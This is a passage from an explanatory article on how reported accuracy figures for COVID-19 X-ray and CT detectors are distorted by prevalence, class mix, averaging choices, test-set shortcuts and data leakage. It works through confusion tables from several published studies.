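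Results from individual image sources in that test show the two ends of the accuracy line. All 119 of the Spanish X-rays came from infected patients, so accuracy on them equaled sensitivity, 89.9%. Other sources had only uninfected patients, so accuracy on those equaled specificity, which ranged from 27% on one group of 67 X-rays to 100% on a group of 39. The overall accuracy of 70.2% depends on how many images the researchers happened to gather from each source.

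The paper reports the detector's negative predictive value as 77.9%, but its counts show that 140 of the 155 negative results were correct, or 90.3%. The misprint makes the detector look much worse than it was at ruling out COVID-19, its main strength.

The largest example is RadGenX, which Kuo, Chiu and colleagues (2022) tested in *Multi-center validation of an artificial intelligence system for detection of COVID-19*. They used X-rays from 5,894 patients with respiratory symptoms in the United States, Italy and Hong Kong, 2,747 of them infected. They had set the threshold beforehand to give 90% sensitivity, but on the new patients sensitivity was 79.1% and specificity was 60.5%. They did not report accuracy, but these figures give 69%.

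Even that 69% accuracy depends on the share of infected patients in the test set. Nine hospital sites supplied 4,559 patients, 31% of them infected. The other 1,335 came from a public collection in which everyone was infected, which raised the prevalence to 47%. At 31% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of 66%.

Kuo and colleagues also compared RadGenX with three radiologists, who decided by majority vote, on 852 patients from Granada in Spain, half of them infected. The radiologists were right about 642 patients (75.4%) and the detector about 595 (69.8%). But the radiologists missed 206 of the 426 infected patients, and the detector missed 73. The radiologists were more accurate because they raised 4 false alarms, against the detector's 184. At these error rates, the detector would have been more accurate than the radiologists if more than 57.5% of the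 patients had been infected.

In *Deep learning-based multi-view fusion model for screening 2019 novel coronavirus pneumonia*, Wu, Hui and colleagues tested a CT detector on a harder task, separating COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. Among 50 test patients, the detector identified 30 of the 37 with COVID-19 (81.1%) and correctly ruled it out in 8 of the 13 with another pneumonia (61.5%), so it was right about 38 patients, or 76%. Diagnosing COVID-19 in every patient would have been right about 37, or 74%. On the 50 patients used for tuning, who had the same mix of diagnoses, the detector's accuracy was 70%, lower than the 74% from diagnosing COVID-19 in every patient.

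### High accuracy beside lower sensitivity

DeepCOVID-XR, an X-ray detector from Northwestern University in the United States, was by contrast better at clearing uninfected patients than at finding infected ones. Wehbe, Sheng and colleagues compared it with five radiologists in *DeepCOVID-XR* (2020), using 300 X-rays from a hospital that had supplied no training images. The detector cleared 152 of the 166 uninfected patients (92%) and found 95 of the 134 infected ones (71%), so it classified 247 of the 300 patients correctly (82%).

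Northwestern University's *A.I. detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays with accuracy and speed* (2020) reported 82% accuracy for the detector and 76% to 81% for the radiologists. The radiologists differed more than that range suggests. One found only 60% of the infected patients, and another had a specificity of only 75%. The detector was significantly more sensitive than one radiologist and significantly more specific than two. It would still have cleared 39 of the 134 infected patients, which matters to a hospital concerned mainly with missed infections.

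On the full set of 2,214 test X-rays, accuracy was 83%, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 93%, all calculated per image. The 324 infected patients had 1,192 X-rays, nearly four each, while the 542 uninfected patients had 1,022, fewer than two each. As a result, 54% of the images but only 37% of the patients were positive. If sensitivity and specificity were the same per patient, this lower share of positives would raise accuracy to 86%.

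*A deep learning algorithm using CT images to screen for Corona virus* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) reported an accuracy of 79.3% on 290 CT images from two hospitals that had supplied no training data. Of these images, 70 came from COVID-19 patients and 220 from patients with other viral pneumonia. The abstract gives a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 83%, but the main text has them the other way round. Only the abstract's figures fit the reported accuracy. They mean 47 right answers on the 70 COVID-19 images and 183 on the other 220, which is 230 of 290, or 79.3%. The main text's figures would give about 71%.

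Wang and colleagues mixed up sensitivity and specificity, then cited the 83% as a "relatively high sensitivity" that made the software suitable for screening. The software missed a third of the COVID-19 images. Labelling every image negative would have given an accuracy of 75.9%.

They also tested the software on 455 images from the hospital that had supplied the training data, and reported an accuracy of 89.5%. For that test, they list one of sensitivity and specificity as 87% and the other as 88%. Accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

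Physics World's *AI checks CT scans for COVID-19* (2020) compared that 89.5% with an accuracy of around 55% for two radiologists. The radiologists read 745 images, 78% of which showed other pneumonia. They identified 71% and 73% of the COVID-19 images, but their accuracy was low because their specificity was only about 50%. In the same article, Michael Lu, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, warned that prevalence can have a major effect on a test's "apparent performance" and called the mix of patients in the Chinese CT studies "an artificial distribution of patients".

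The last column of this table gives the accuracy of whichever single answer, "yes" or "no", would have been right more often.

| Detector | Cases | Infected | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svita_DL8 (X-ray) | 430 | 177 | 91.5% | 55.3% | 70.2% | 58.8% ("no") |
| RadGenX (X-ray) | 5,894 | 2,747 | 79.1% | 60.5% | 69.2% | 53.4% ("no") |
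| Wu and colleagues (CT) | 50 | 37 | 81.1% | 61.5% | 76.0% | 74.0% ("yes") |
| DeepCOVID-XR (X-ray) | 300 | 134 | 70.9% | 91.6% | 82.3% | 55.3% ("no") |
| Wang and colleagues (CT) | 290 | 70 | 67% | 83% | 79.3% | 75.9% ("no") |

DeepCOVID-XR's accuracy is 13 percentage points higher than RadGenX's. If each system kept its sensitivity and specificity in a group where 80% of patients were infected, both would be 75% accurate. If only 5% were infected, DeepCOVID-XR would be 91% accurate and RadGenX 61%. These figures don't show which system is better, because the two were tested on X-rays from different patients.

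### When accuracy measures harm correctly

There is a reasonable defence of accuracy. One minus accuracy is the number of wrong answers per patient, and wrong answers are what hurt people. With C_miss and C_alarm again standing for the harm of each error, the expected harm per patient is

harm = p × (1 − sensitivity) × C_miss + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × C_alarm

If a miss and a false alarm each have a weight of 1, the average weighted error per patient equals one minus accuracy. So accuracy is a defensible measure if the two errors are equally bad and the test set has the same share of infected patients as the place where people will use the detector.

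A missed infection and a false alarm rarely do equal harm, but accuracy counts them equally. Among 10,000 people at 5% prevalence, choosing A over B avoids 275 misses and adds 3,610 false alarms, so A is the better choice if a miss does more than about 13 times the harm of a false alarm. If a miss is only ten times as harmful, B is the better choice and also has the higher accuracy, but accuracy understates its benefit. Counting each miss as ten false alarms, the total harm is equivalent to 5,000 false alarms with no detector and 3,190 with B, a reduction of more than a third, while accuracy rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

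At 50% prevalence, A misses 2,750 fewer infected patients than B but raises 1,900 more false alarms. A is better unless a false alarm does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a miss, which is hard to imagine for an infectious disease. Accuracy also favours A, so the relative harm assigned to the two errors hardly matters.

Putting the local prevalence into the formula corrects for a difference in prevalence only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Kuo and colleagues assumed this when they simulated RadGenX at prevalences from 3.3% to 33.3%, stating that a test's sensitivity and specificity are fixed. But in their own results, the detector's AUC was 0.90 for patients with severe symptoms, 0.81 for moderate and 0.72 for mild, which casts doubt on that assumption. A clinic that tests many people with mild symptoms will often have both a lower prevalence and patients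 whose infections are harder to see. The sensitivity used in the formula would then be too high, and the detector would miss more people than calculated.

Their simulation also gave a positive predictive value of 8.8% at 3.33% prevalence, which is too high. With a specificity of 60.5%, even a detector that found every infected patient could reach only 8.0%, and RadGenX's sensitivity and specificity give 6.5%. The simulation's figure of 50.5% at 33.3% prevalence is consistent with those rates.

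Kuo and colleagues suggested using the detector to decide who can go without a PCR test when infection is uncommon, because its negative predictive value is above 98.5% whenever prevalence is below 4.5%. Among 10,000 patients at 4.5% prevalence, the detector would clear about 5,870, saving 59% of the PCR tests. But 94 of those cleared would be infected, so the detector would miss about one in five of the 450 infected patients despite its high negative predictive value. That might be acceptable where tests are very scarce.

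### Balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Researchers have proposed other single-number measures that are harder to inflate with an imbalanced test set, but many papers do not use them. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 68 papers from 2019 and 2020 on classifying chest X-rays, excluding those on COVID-19 because of their poor quality. In 54 of them, the rarer class made up less than a third of the test images. Fifty of the 54 used AUC or accuracy as the main measure, and 30 reported only measures that the more common class dominates.

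Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), an average that stays low if either of them is low. In terms of the confusion table, with TP for infected patients found, FN for infected patients missed, FP for false alarms and TN for uninfected patients cleared,

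F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the detector's answers and the reference results. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if the detector does no better than chance, and −1 if they always disagree:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

At 5% prevalence, detector A finds 475 infections out of every 10,000 people, misses 25, raises 3,800 false alarms and correctly clears 5,700 people. Its F1 is 950/4,775, or 0.20, and its MCC is 0.24.

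| Measure | A at 5% | B at 5% | A at 50% | B at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.75% | 95.1% | 77.5% | 69% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 69% | 77.5% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| MCC | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

A test that calls every patient negative, or every patient positive, has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so no test can score well by ignoring the images. Balanced accuracy does not change with prevalence, which makes it useful for comparing tests on different mixes of patients, but it does not show what share of a test's positive answers will be right in a particular clinic. A's balanced accuracy is 77.5% whether 11% or 70% of its positive answers are right. Like the threshold rule that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity, balanced accuracy implicitly counts a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm at 1% prevalence.

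F1 leaves out the uninfected patients whom the detector correctly clears. This is a strength at 5% prevalence, because a detector that labels everyone uninfected gets an F1 of zero. But at 50%, a detector that labels everyone infected gets 0.67, which is higher than B's 0.56. F1 also depends on which group counts as positive. At 5% prevalence, B's F1 is 0.45 if infected patients are the positive group and 0.97 if uninfected patients are.

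In *Development and prospective validation of COVID-19 chest X-ray screening model for patients*, Drozdov, Szubert and colleagues (2021) tested their detector, CovIx, on 3,289 X-rays from emergency departments in Glasgow. They reported a sensitivity of up to 0.83 and an F1 of up to 0.71. If both figures come from the same setting, the precision was about 0.62, so nearly four in ten positive results were false alarms. Readers can't calculate the specificity from these figures without also knowing the prevalence.

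The MCC uses all four counts and doesn't depend on which group counts as positive. But it falls when infection becomes rare, from 0.59 to 0.24 for A, even though the detector is unchanged. It also doesn't show which kind of error the detector makes. At 50% prevalence, a detector with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, the reverse of A's, has the same MCC, accuracy and balanced accuracy as A but misses eight times as many infected patients.

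### The precision–recall curve

All the measures in that table describe a detector at one threshold. Like the ROC curve, the precision–recall curve covers every threshold, but it plots precision against sensitivity. Precision depends on prevalence, so the curve does too.

The twelve patients from the section on thresholds show the difference. Four were infected, and as the threshold falls to include each of them in turn, precision is 100%, 67%, 75% and 50%. The average of these, 0.73, is a common estimate of the area under the precision–recall curve. If there were ten uninfected patients at each score where there had been one, the prevalence would fall from 33% to 4.8%. The ROC curve and its AUC of 0.81 would not change, but the four precisions would become 100%, 17%, 23% and 9%, and their average would fall to 0.37.

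Mosquera and colleagues found the same thing in real X-rays. They trained a network to recognize 14 findings in a large public collection from the US National Institutes of Health. The AUC was 0.91 for edema (fluid in the lung tissue) and 0.89 for effusion (fluid around the lungs), so the network seemed equally good at both. But the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.05 for edema and 0.39 for effusion, so they concluded that the network would be little use for detecting edema.

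That conclusion is fair for a hospital where edema is as rare as in the collection, but it does not mean that the network is worse at telling patients with edema from those without it. A detector with random scores has an area under the precision–recall curve roughly equal to the prevalence, so an area of 0.05 is many times better than chance for a finding in 0.5% of patients and no better than chance for one in 5%. Papers that report this area need to give the prevalence too.

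Measures of how well a score works as a probability can also mislead when a disease is rare. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the detector's score and the truth, which is 1 for infected patients and 0 for uninfected ones, so a perfect detector gets 0. Mosquera and colleagues describe a model that gives a score of 0 to every patient in a group of one infected and 99 uninfected patients. Its Brier score is 0.01, which looks nearly perfect. They recommend calculating the Brier score separately for infected and uninfected patients and adding the two. The same model then gets 1, which is worse than the 0.5 it would get by giving every patient a score of 0.5.

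## What one accuracy figure hides when there are three diagnoses

Most chest X-ray detectors for COVID-19 sort images into three classes: normal, another kind of pneumonia, and COVID-19. The network gives each image three probabilities that add up to 1 and assigns the class with the highest probability. Three-class accuracy is the share of images classified correctly. Classifying a COVID-19 patient as normal counts as one error, and so does classifying a healthy person as having pneumonia.

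Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues (2026) built a detector of this kind and published its full confusion tables in *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*. They took ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on 7,276 X-rays from public collections. Its three-class accuracy was 96.8% on another 847 public images. They then tested it on 320 X-rays from Adan Hospital in Kuwait and its affiliated clinics, which had supplied no training images.

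| True diagnosis | Answer: normal | Answer: other viral pneumonia | Answer: COVID-19 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 164 | 7 | 1 | 172 |
| Other viral pneumonia | 2 | 52 | 5 | 59 |
| COVID-19 | 3 | 2 | 84 | 89 |
| All | 169 | 61 | 90 | 320 |

The right answers are on the diagonal. They add up to 300 of 320, an accuracy of 93.75%.

### Two accuracies from the same answers

A doctor who only wants to know whether a patient has COVID-19 can merge the normal and other-pneumonia classes. The detector identified 84 of the 89 COVID-19 patients (94.4%) and classified 225 of the other 231 (97.4%) as not having it, so it was right about 309 of 320 patients (96.6%). Nine of its 20 original errors confused the two merged classes and no longer count.

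Both figures are correct, but a paper that prints only one of them may not say which it is. The same table gives an accuracy of 95.9% for normal against the rest and 95.0% for other pneumonia against the rest, so all three yes-or-no figures are higher than the three-class one. For any detector that makes mistakes, the average yes-or-no accuracy is higher than the three-class accuracy, because each mistake counts against only two of the three classes, the true one and the one the detector chose. The average yes-or-no error rate is therefore two thirds of the three-class error rate. A detector that guessed at random among three classes would be right a third of the time but have an average yes-or-no accuracy of 56%. With ten classes, those figures would be 10% and 82%.

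A system can therefore easily have a 4% error rate across three classes and a 2% error rate in distinguishing COVID-19 from the rest, which would reconcile the figures on Alibaba Cloud's product page.

### False alarms depend on who the uninfected patients are

The 97.4% specificity combines two very different groups. The table below shows how many patients without COVID-19 the detector correctly classified as negative, in the public images and in the hospital images.

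| Patients without COVID-19 | Public images | Hospital images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 249 of 250 (99.6%) | 171 of 172 (99.4%) |
| Other viral pneumonia | 234 of 235 (99.6%) | 54 of 59 (91.5%) |
| Both | 483 of 485 (99.6%) | 225 of 231 (97.4%) |

The detector's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 93.7%, a drop Masoomi and colleagues describe as modest. But among patients with another viral pneumonia, for whom a doctor would most want help, the share it wrongly classified as having COVID-19 rose from 0.4% to 8.5%. The share wrongly classified as having COVID-19 hardly changed among people with normal lungs.

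Other detectors also do worse at separating COVID-19 from other viral pneumonia. *Differentiation of COVID-19 from other types of viral pneumonia* (Enshaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier X-ray detector with an AUC of 0.966 for separating COVID-19 from viral and bacterial pneumonia together, but 0.867 for separating it from viral pneumonia alone.

How often a COVID-19 answer is right also depends on how many of the patients are infected and on the mix of uninfected patients. In the Kuwaiti test, 84 of the 90 COVID-19 answers were right, a positive predictive value of 93%, but 28% of the patients had the disease. If 1% had it and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would find 94 of the 100 infected people among 10,000 and raise about 257 false alarms, so only 27% of its COVID-19 answers would be right. That figure assumes that a quarter of the uninfected people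 have viral pneumonia, as in the test. It would be 62% if all of them had normal lungs and 10% if all of them had viral pneumonia.

The 91.5% is based on only 59 patients, five of whom were false alarms, so the true false-positive rate in this group could be anywhere from about 4% to 18%. Masoomi and colleagues list the small number of pneumonia cases as a limitation, as well as the use of hospital images from a single centre. They also point out that a positive RT-PCR test confirmed every COVID-19 case, but where no virus test was available for the other pneumonias, doctors labelled them from symptoms, laboratory results and the X-ray findings themselves. A patient whose X-ray looked typical of another virus was then more likely to get that label, which could make the detector look better than it is, though some wrong labels could equally make it look worse.

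Masoomi and colleagues did not check for shortcuts either. A shortcut is a feature unrelated to the disease, such as a text marker on the image, that happens to separate the classes. In later work, they plan to look for shortcuts by hiding markers, borders and everything else outside the lungs and seeing whether the detector's predictions change.

The hospital set also left out patients with mixed infections or an uncertain diagnosis, and it had no class for bacterial pneumonia or heart failure. The detector has to give such patients one of its three labels, and the test does not show how often that label would be COVID-19.

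### How normal images raise the total

Three-class accuracy is the average of the sensitivities for the three classes, weighted by the number of images in each class. Adding images from the class the detector identifies best therefore raises accuracy. Suppose Masoomi and colleagues had tested 1,000 more normal X-rays and the detector had made errors on them at the same rate. Three-class accuracy would rise from 93.75% to 95.0%, and accuracy for COVID-19 against the rest from 96.6% to 98.7%. The detector would be no better at identifying any of the classes, and its positive predictive value for COVID-19 would fall from 93% to 88%.

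The number of normal images can even determine who scores higher in a comparison. Enshaei and colleagues trained a detector on the same three diagnoses at a Toronto hospital and compared it with the majority vote of four radiologists. They used X-rays taken within three days of a positive virus test, and PCR had confirmed every viral pneumonia. Each test set had 138 COVID-19, 185 other viral pneumonia and 161 normal images.

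| | Sensitivity, COVID-19 | Sensitivity, other viral pneumonia | Sensitivity, normal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 74.6% | 73.3% | 81.4% | 76.4% |
| Four radiologists, majority vote | 46.0% | 67.3% | 98.2% | 71.8% |

The gap in accuracy is less than five points, but the gap in COVID-19 sensitivity is almost 29. The radiologists recognized nearly every normal X-ray and missed more than half of the COVID-19 cases. At these rates, about 300 normal images instead of 161 would have made the two equally accurate, and with more than that the radiologists would have come out ahead. (One of the four, reading alone, was already more accurate than the detector, at 78.6%.)

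Software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina has the same problem, as Fazekas and Kovács (2023) explain in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. The useful part of each photograph is a disk, and the pixels outside it, about 30% of the image, are easy to identify as not vessels. Some researchers counted these pixels and others did not, usually without saying so. Counting them raises accuracy and specificity, and Fazekas and Kovács found that the rankings in 100 papers were based on figures that were not comparable.

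### A table summed over 50 runs

*A Free Web Service for Fast COVID-19 Classification of Chest X-Ray Images* (Bermudez Castro, Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that a group in Rio de Janeiro put online. It sorted X-rays into "no finding", "lung opacity" (cloudy areas from causes other than COVID-19) and COVID-19, which was the rare class. The group ran the experiment 50 times and added up the results, so the counts below are of classifications, not patients.

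| True class | Answer: no finding | Answer: lung opacity | Answer: COVID-19 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 53,821 | 3,552 | 763 | 58,136 |
| Lung opacity | 3,116 | 46,620 | 1,380 | 51,116 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 356 | 2,712 | 3,068 |
| All | 56,937 | 50,528 | 4,855 | 112,320 |

The total of 112,320 comes from repeated runs that each used only about 2,250 images, of which about 61 showed COVID-19. The whole study had 394 COVID-19 images, so the 3,068 answers in the bottom row are repeated classifications of at most 394 images. Repeating the test adds no new patients, though it does show how much the result depends on how the images were divided.

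Three-class accuracy is 91.8%, and accuracy for COVID-19 against the rest is 97.8%. But only 2.7% of the answers were for images showing COVID-19, so answering "not COVID-19" every time would have been 97.3% accurate. Of the 4,855 answers of "COVID-19", 2,712 were right, a positive predictive value of 56%, compared with 93% for the Kuwaiti detector. The Brazilian figure is lower because a smaller share of the images showed COVID-19. With Kuwait's share of 28%, the same error rates would have given a positive predictive value of about 95%.

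The zero in the bottom row means that the classifier never called a COVID-19 image normal in 50 runs. In Toronto, by contrast, at least three of the four radiologists saw no sign of disease in 15% of the COVID-19 X-rays. Enshaei and colleagues left those images out of the comparison above, and when they put them back into the test, their detector's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 72.1%. The Brazilian collection probably contained few infected people with normal-looking lungs, which made its images easier to classify.

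### Macro and weighted averages

Many papers condense the three classes into one average of sensitivity, precision or F1. A macro average gives every class the same weight, while a weighted average gives each class a weight in proportion to its number of images. With m₁, m₂ and m₃ for the measure in each class, n₁, n₂ and n₃ for the numbers of images, and N for their total,

macro average = (m₁ + m₂ + m₃) / 3

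weighted average = (n₁ × m₁ + n₂ × m₂ + n₃ × m₃) / N

Weighted sensitivity always equals accuracy, because multiplying each class's sensitivity by its number of images gives the number of right answers in that class, so a paper that lists both reports the same result twice. Fazekas and Kovács found that a highly influential paper on skin lesions had weighted its figures this way. Its "sensitivity" was therefore accuracy, and its "specificity" had no common interpretation.

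The averages for the two confusion tables above are as follows.

| Measure | Kuwaiti hospital | Brazilian web service |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (weighted sensitivity) | 93.8% | 91.8% |
| Macro sensitivity | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| Weighted F1 | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| Macro F1 | 92.2% | 84.6% |
| Macro precision | 91.9% | 80.9% |

Macro and weighted F1 are nearly the same for the hospital, but for the web service macro F1 is more than seven points lower, because F1 for COVID-19 is only 68% and that class has very little weight in the weighted average. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) constructed a more extreme example in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, with classes of 800, 150 and 50 images. Accuracy was 0.890 and weighted F1 was 0.888, but macro F1 was 0.707 because F1 for the smallest class was only 0.444.

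Macro averages can still depend on prevalence. If the mix of classes changes but the detector's error rates do not, macro precision changes while macro sensitivity stays the same, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows. The web service's low macro precision reflects the 2.7% share of COVID-19 images as much as the classifier's errors.

Averages can also hide a weak class when all the classes are about the same size. In *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, Hathalia, Elegbede and Liu (2026) reported a three-class accuracy of 95.7%, and macro sensitivity works out to 95.8%. Their network recognized 99.2% of normal images but 90.0% of pneumonia images, and it labeled most of the missed pneumonia images as normal.

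*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for testing image-analysis software, accepts accuracy for several classes only when all errors are equally harmful and the mix of patients is realistic. The same two conditions apply to a yes-or-no detector. Even when both are met, it recommends reporting separate results for each class.

### What a full table lets a reader check

Separate results for each class don't fully show which diagnoses the detector confused with each other. Masoomi and colleagues printed the sensitivity, specificity and precision of every class as well as the full table. From those three measures and the class sizes, a reader can work out how many images of each class the detector got wrong and how many wrong answers of each kind it gave, but five different tables fit the hospital figures. In one of them, 2 of the 59 patients with viral pneumonia got a COVID-19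 answer, and in another 6 did, so the specificity for this group could be anywhere from 89.8% to 96.6%. Only the full table shows that it was 91.5%.

Masoomi and colleagues write that the hospital errors were most often between viral pneumonia and COVID-19, but their table has seven such errors and nine between viral pneumonia and normal. The statement is true of the public images, where the counts are twelve and nine. It is also defensible for the hospital images if errors are measured as a rate, since there were many more normal images to misclassify.

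The probabilities have a more serious problem. Masoomi and colleagues report a Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, for each class against the rest. They take the score of 0.0017 for the normal class on the hospital images as a sign that the probabilities are reliable. The errors in the table make that score impossible if the model's answer was the class with the highest probability, as is usual.

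- The detector gave eight normal images another answer. Another class had a higher probability, so the probability of "normal" was below 1/2, and the squared error for each image was more than 1/4.
- It called five other images normal. "Normal" had the highest of three probabilities, which must be at least 1/3, so the squared error for each image was at least 1/9.

Even if the detector was perfectly certain and right about the other 307 images, the score must be at least

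(8 × 1/4 + 5 × 1/9) / 320 = 0.0080

This is almost five times the reported figure. The same calculation gives a minimum for the other classes and for the public images.

| Class | Hospital: lowest possible | Hospital: reported | Public: lowest possible | Public: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0080 | 0.0017 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 |
| Other viral pneumonia | 0.0086 | 0.0035 | 0.0041 | 0.0007 |
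| COVID-19 | 0.0060 | 0.0021 | 0.0050 | 0.0008 |

All six reported Brier scores are too low to be possible. If each were ten times larger, all six would be possible, so a misplaced decimal point may be the cause, though that is a guess. The confusion tables may well be right, since the paper's accuracies and averages agree with them apart from small errors. But the Brier scores as printed can't support the conclusion that the detector's probabilities are trustworthy.

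The Brazilian paper gives two different figures for COVID-19 sensitivity: 88.4% in its summed table and 84.4% in a second table, which averages the 50 runs. Adding up counts and averaging percentages can give different results. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate on 10 images and 80% accurate on 90. The average of the two percentages is 85%, but accuracy over all 100 images is 81%. In the Brazilian study, however, the runs had a standard deviation of only 3.2 points, so averaging could explain a four-point gap only if the number of COVID-19 images had varied greatly from run to run. A misprint is more likely. The paper's conclusion puts sensitivity and specificity above 89%, which matches neither figure.

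Fazekas and Kovács automated this kind of check for papers that print no confusion table, which they say is the usual case. Given the number of positive and negative images, their software searches for a table that would reproduce all the published figures after rounding. If no such table exists, either a figure is wrong or the researchers did not run the test as they described it. In the retina papers, about 30% of the scores were impossible whether or not the researchers had counted the pixels outside the disk.

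## How the choice of test images inflates the results

Three chest X-ray detectors correctly classified 86% to 88% of the images in a popular public collection, but only 22% to 45% of those from a hospital trust in Leeds, England. The possible diagnoses were the same three in both tests, and only the images differed. A test set can inflate a detector's accuracy by containing patients who are easier to diagnose than those a hospital sees, or by containing clues to the diagnosis that have nothing to do with the lungs.

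### How a network learns the source of an image

In early 2020, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were public. Developers without access to hospital records took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their other images from an older one, often from a different country. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore also separated infected from uninfected patients.

Suppose all the infected patients come from source A, where staff mark the patient's right side with a thick letter R, and all the uninfected ones come from source B, where the letter is thin. The signs of disease in the lungs don't separate the two groups perfectly. In Cochrane's review, people reading X-rays found only 73% of the infected patients. Because the thickness of the letter does separate them perfectly, a filter that responds to thick letters reduces the training error faster than one that responds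 to hazy patches. Once the letter predicts nearly every label, so little error remains that further training barely improves the filters for the lungs.

The developers then test the detector on images they held back from training. Those images come from the same two sources, so the letter predicts infection just as well in them. The AUC doesn't reveal the fault either, because every infected patient scores higher than every uninfected one. Only testing on images from a third source reveals it, and the kind of error depends on which of the original sources the new images resemble. The table shows results for a detector that uses only the letter, when 30% of patients are infected.

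| Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from sources A and B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New hospital with thick letters | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| New hospital with thin letters | 0% | 100% | 70% |

Real detectors use a mixture of clues, some of them genuine, so they usually fall less far than this.

### Children, duplicates and severe cases

A patient's age can inflate the results in the same way as the letter. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2021), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues found that 16 of the 62 papers they reviewed took their pneumonia patients from a collection of children aged one to five. Most COVID-19 patients in the public collections were adults. A network can distinguish a small child's chest from an adult's by size and shape alone, so a detector trained on this mix could score well by labelling every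 adult as having COVID-19.

Maguolo and Nanni, in *A critic evaluation of methods for COVID-19 automatic detection from X-ray images* (2021), tested how much of the published accuracy depended on the lungs. They blacked out the middle of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained networks on what was left around the edges. The results were similar to those for whole images. A high score on those datasets is therefore no evidence that a network uses the lungs, although a network given the whole image may still use them.

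Merging public collections can also duplicate images, because some collections already contain others. Roberts and colleagues called the merged collections "Frankenstein datasets". If the same X-ray appears twice under different file names, a random split can put one copy in the training data and the other in the test set. The detector is then tested on an image it was trained on, which can inflate its measured accuracy.

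CT scans make it much more likely that images of the same patient end up in both the training and test data, since each scan yields hundreds of slices and neighbouring slices look almost identical. If a developer trained on a random 80% of all slices and tested on the rest, and each patient contributed only two slices, 80% of the test slices would have another slice from the same patient in the training data. With three slices per patient the share is 96%, and with ten it is practically 100%. A network that memorized each training patient and guessed for everyone else would be nearly perfect on this test but no better than chance on a new patient. Developers avoid the problem by splitting the data by patient, so that all of a person's images are in either the training set or the test set.

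Even without any shortcut or leak, a test set can be too easy because its infected patients are too ill. The AUC averages over all the infected patients, so for a mixed group it is the weighted average of the AUCs for its parts. With s for the share of infected patients who are severely ill,

AUC = s × AUC (severe) + (1 − s) × AUC (mild)

RadGenX had an AUC of 0.90 for severe cases and 0.72 for mild ones. If both figures refer to the same uninfected patients, its AUC would be 0.86 on a test set where 80% of the infected patients are severe cases and the rest are mild, and 0.76 on one where only 20% are severe. Public COVID-19 images lean towards severe cases because many of them came from figures in medical papers, which tend to show clear examples of the disease.

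### DeGrave's two datasets

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of the University of Washington built a detector in the usual way and then analyzed it. They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network common in published detectors, first on everyday photographs and then on X-rays. They assembled two datasets.

| | Infected | Not infected |
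|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 X-rays from 262 patients, collected from figures in papers and from websites | 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at one American hospital |
| Dataset II | 1,596 X-rays from 1,015 patients in the hospital system of Valencia, Spain | 96,270 X-rays from 63,939 patients at one hospital in Valencia |

Dataset I was built the same way as the datasets behind the most popular early detectors. A model that labeled every image in it COVID-negative would be 99.6% accurate, so DeGrave and colleagues used the AUC instead of accuracy. Dataset II was meant to be a fairer test, since its COVID-positive and COVID-negative images came from the same region and were published by the same research team.

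Networks trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from Dataset I but lost half of their performance on Dataset II. DeGrave and colleagues probably measured performance as the distance of the AUC above 0.5, in which case an AUC close to 1 would have dropped to about 0.75. Training on Dataset II and testing on Dataset I gave the same pattern, which surprised them. Although the two Valencian groups came from the same region, the uninfected patients came from a single hospital and the infected ones from several, and the X-rays dated from different periods.

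A drop in performance on new images has other possible causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested three. The network might have been so complex that it learned accidental details, but a smaller network and a simple statistical model did no better on the other dataset. Training the network on COVID-19 alone, rather than alongside 14 other findings, did not help either. Finally, a positive label might have meant different things in the two datasets. Images from medical papers usually show visible disease, whereas the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients there could have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the team counted a Valencian X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

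That last test matters most because it rules out the simplest version of the argument that the public cases were just easier to see. But a radiologist can note faint signs as well as striking ones, so differences in severity could still explain part of the gap.

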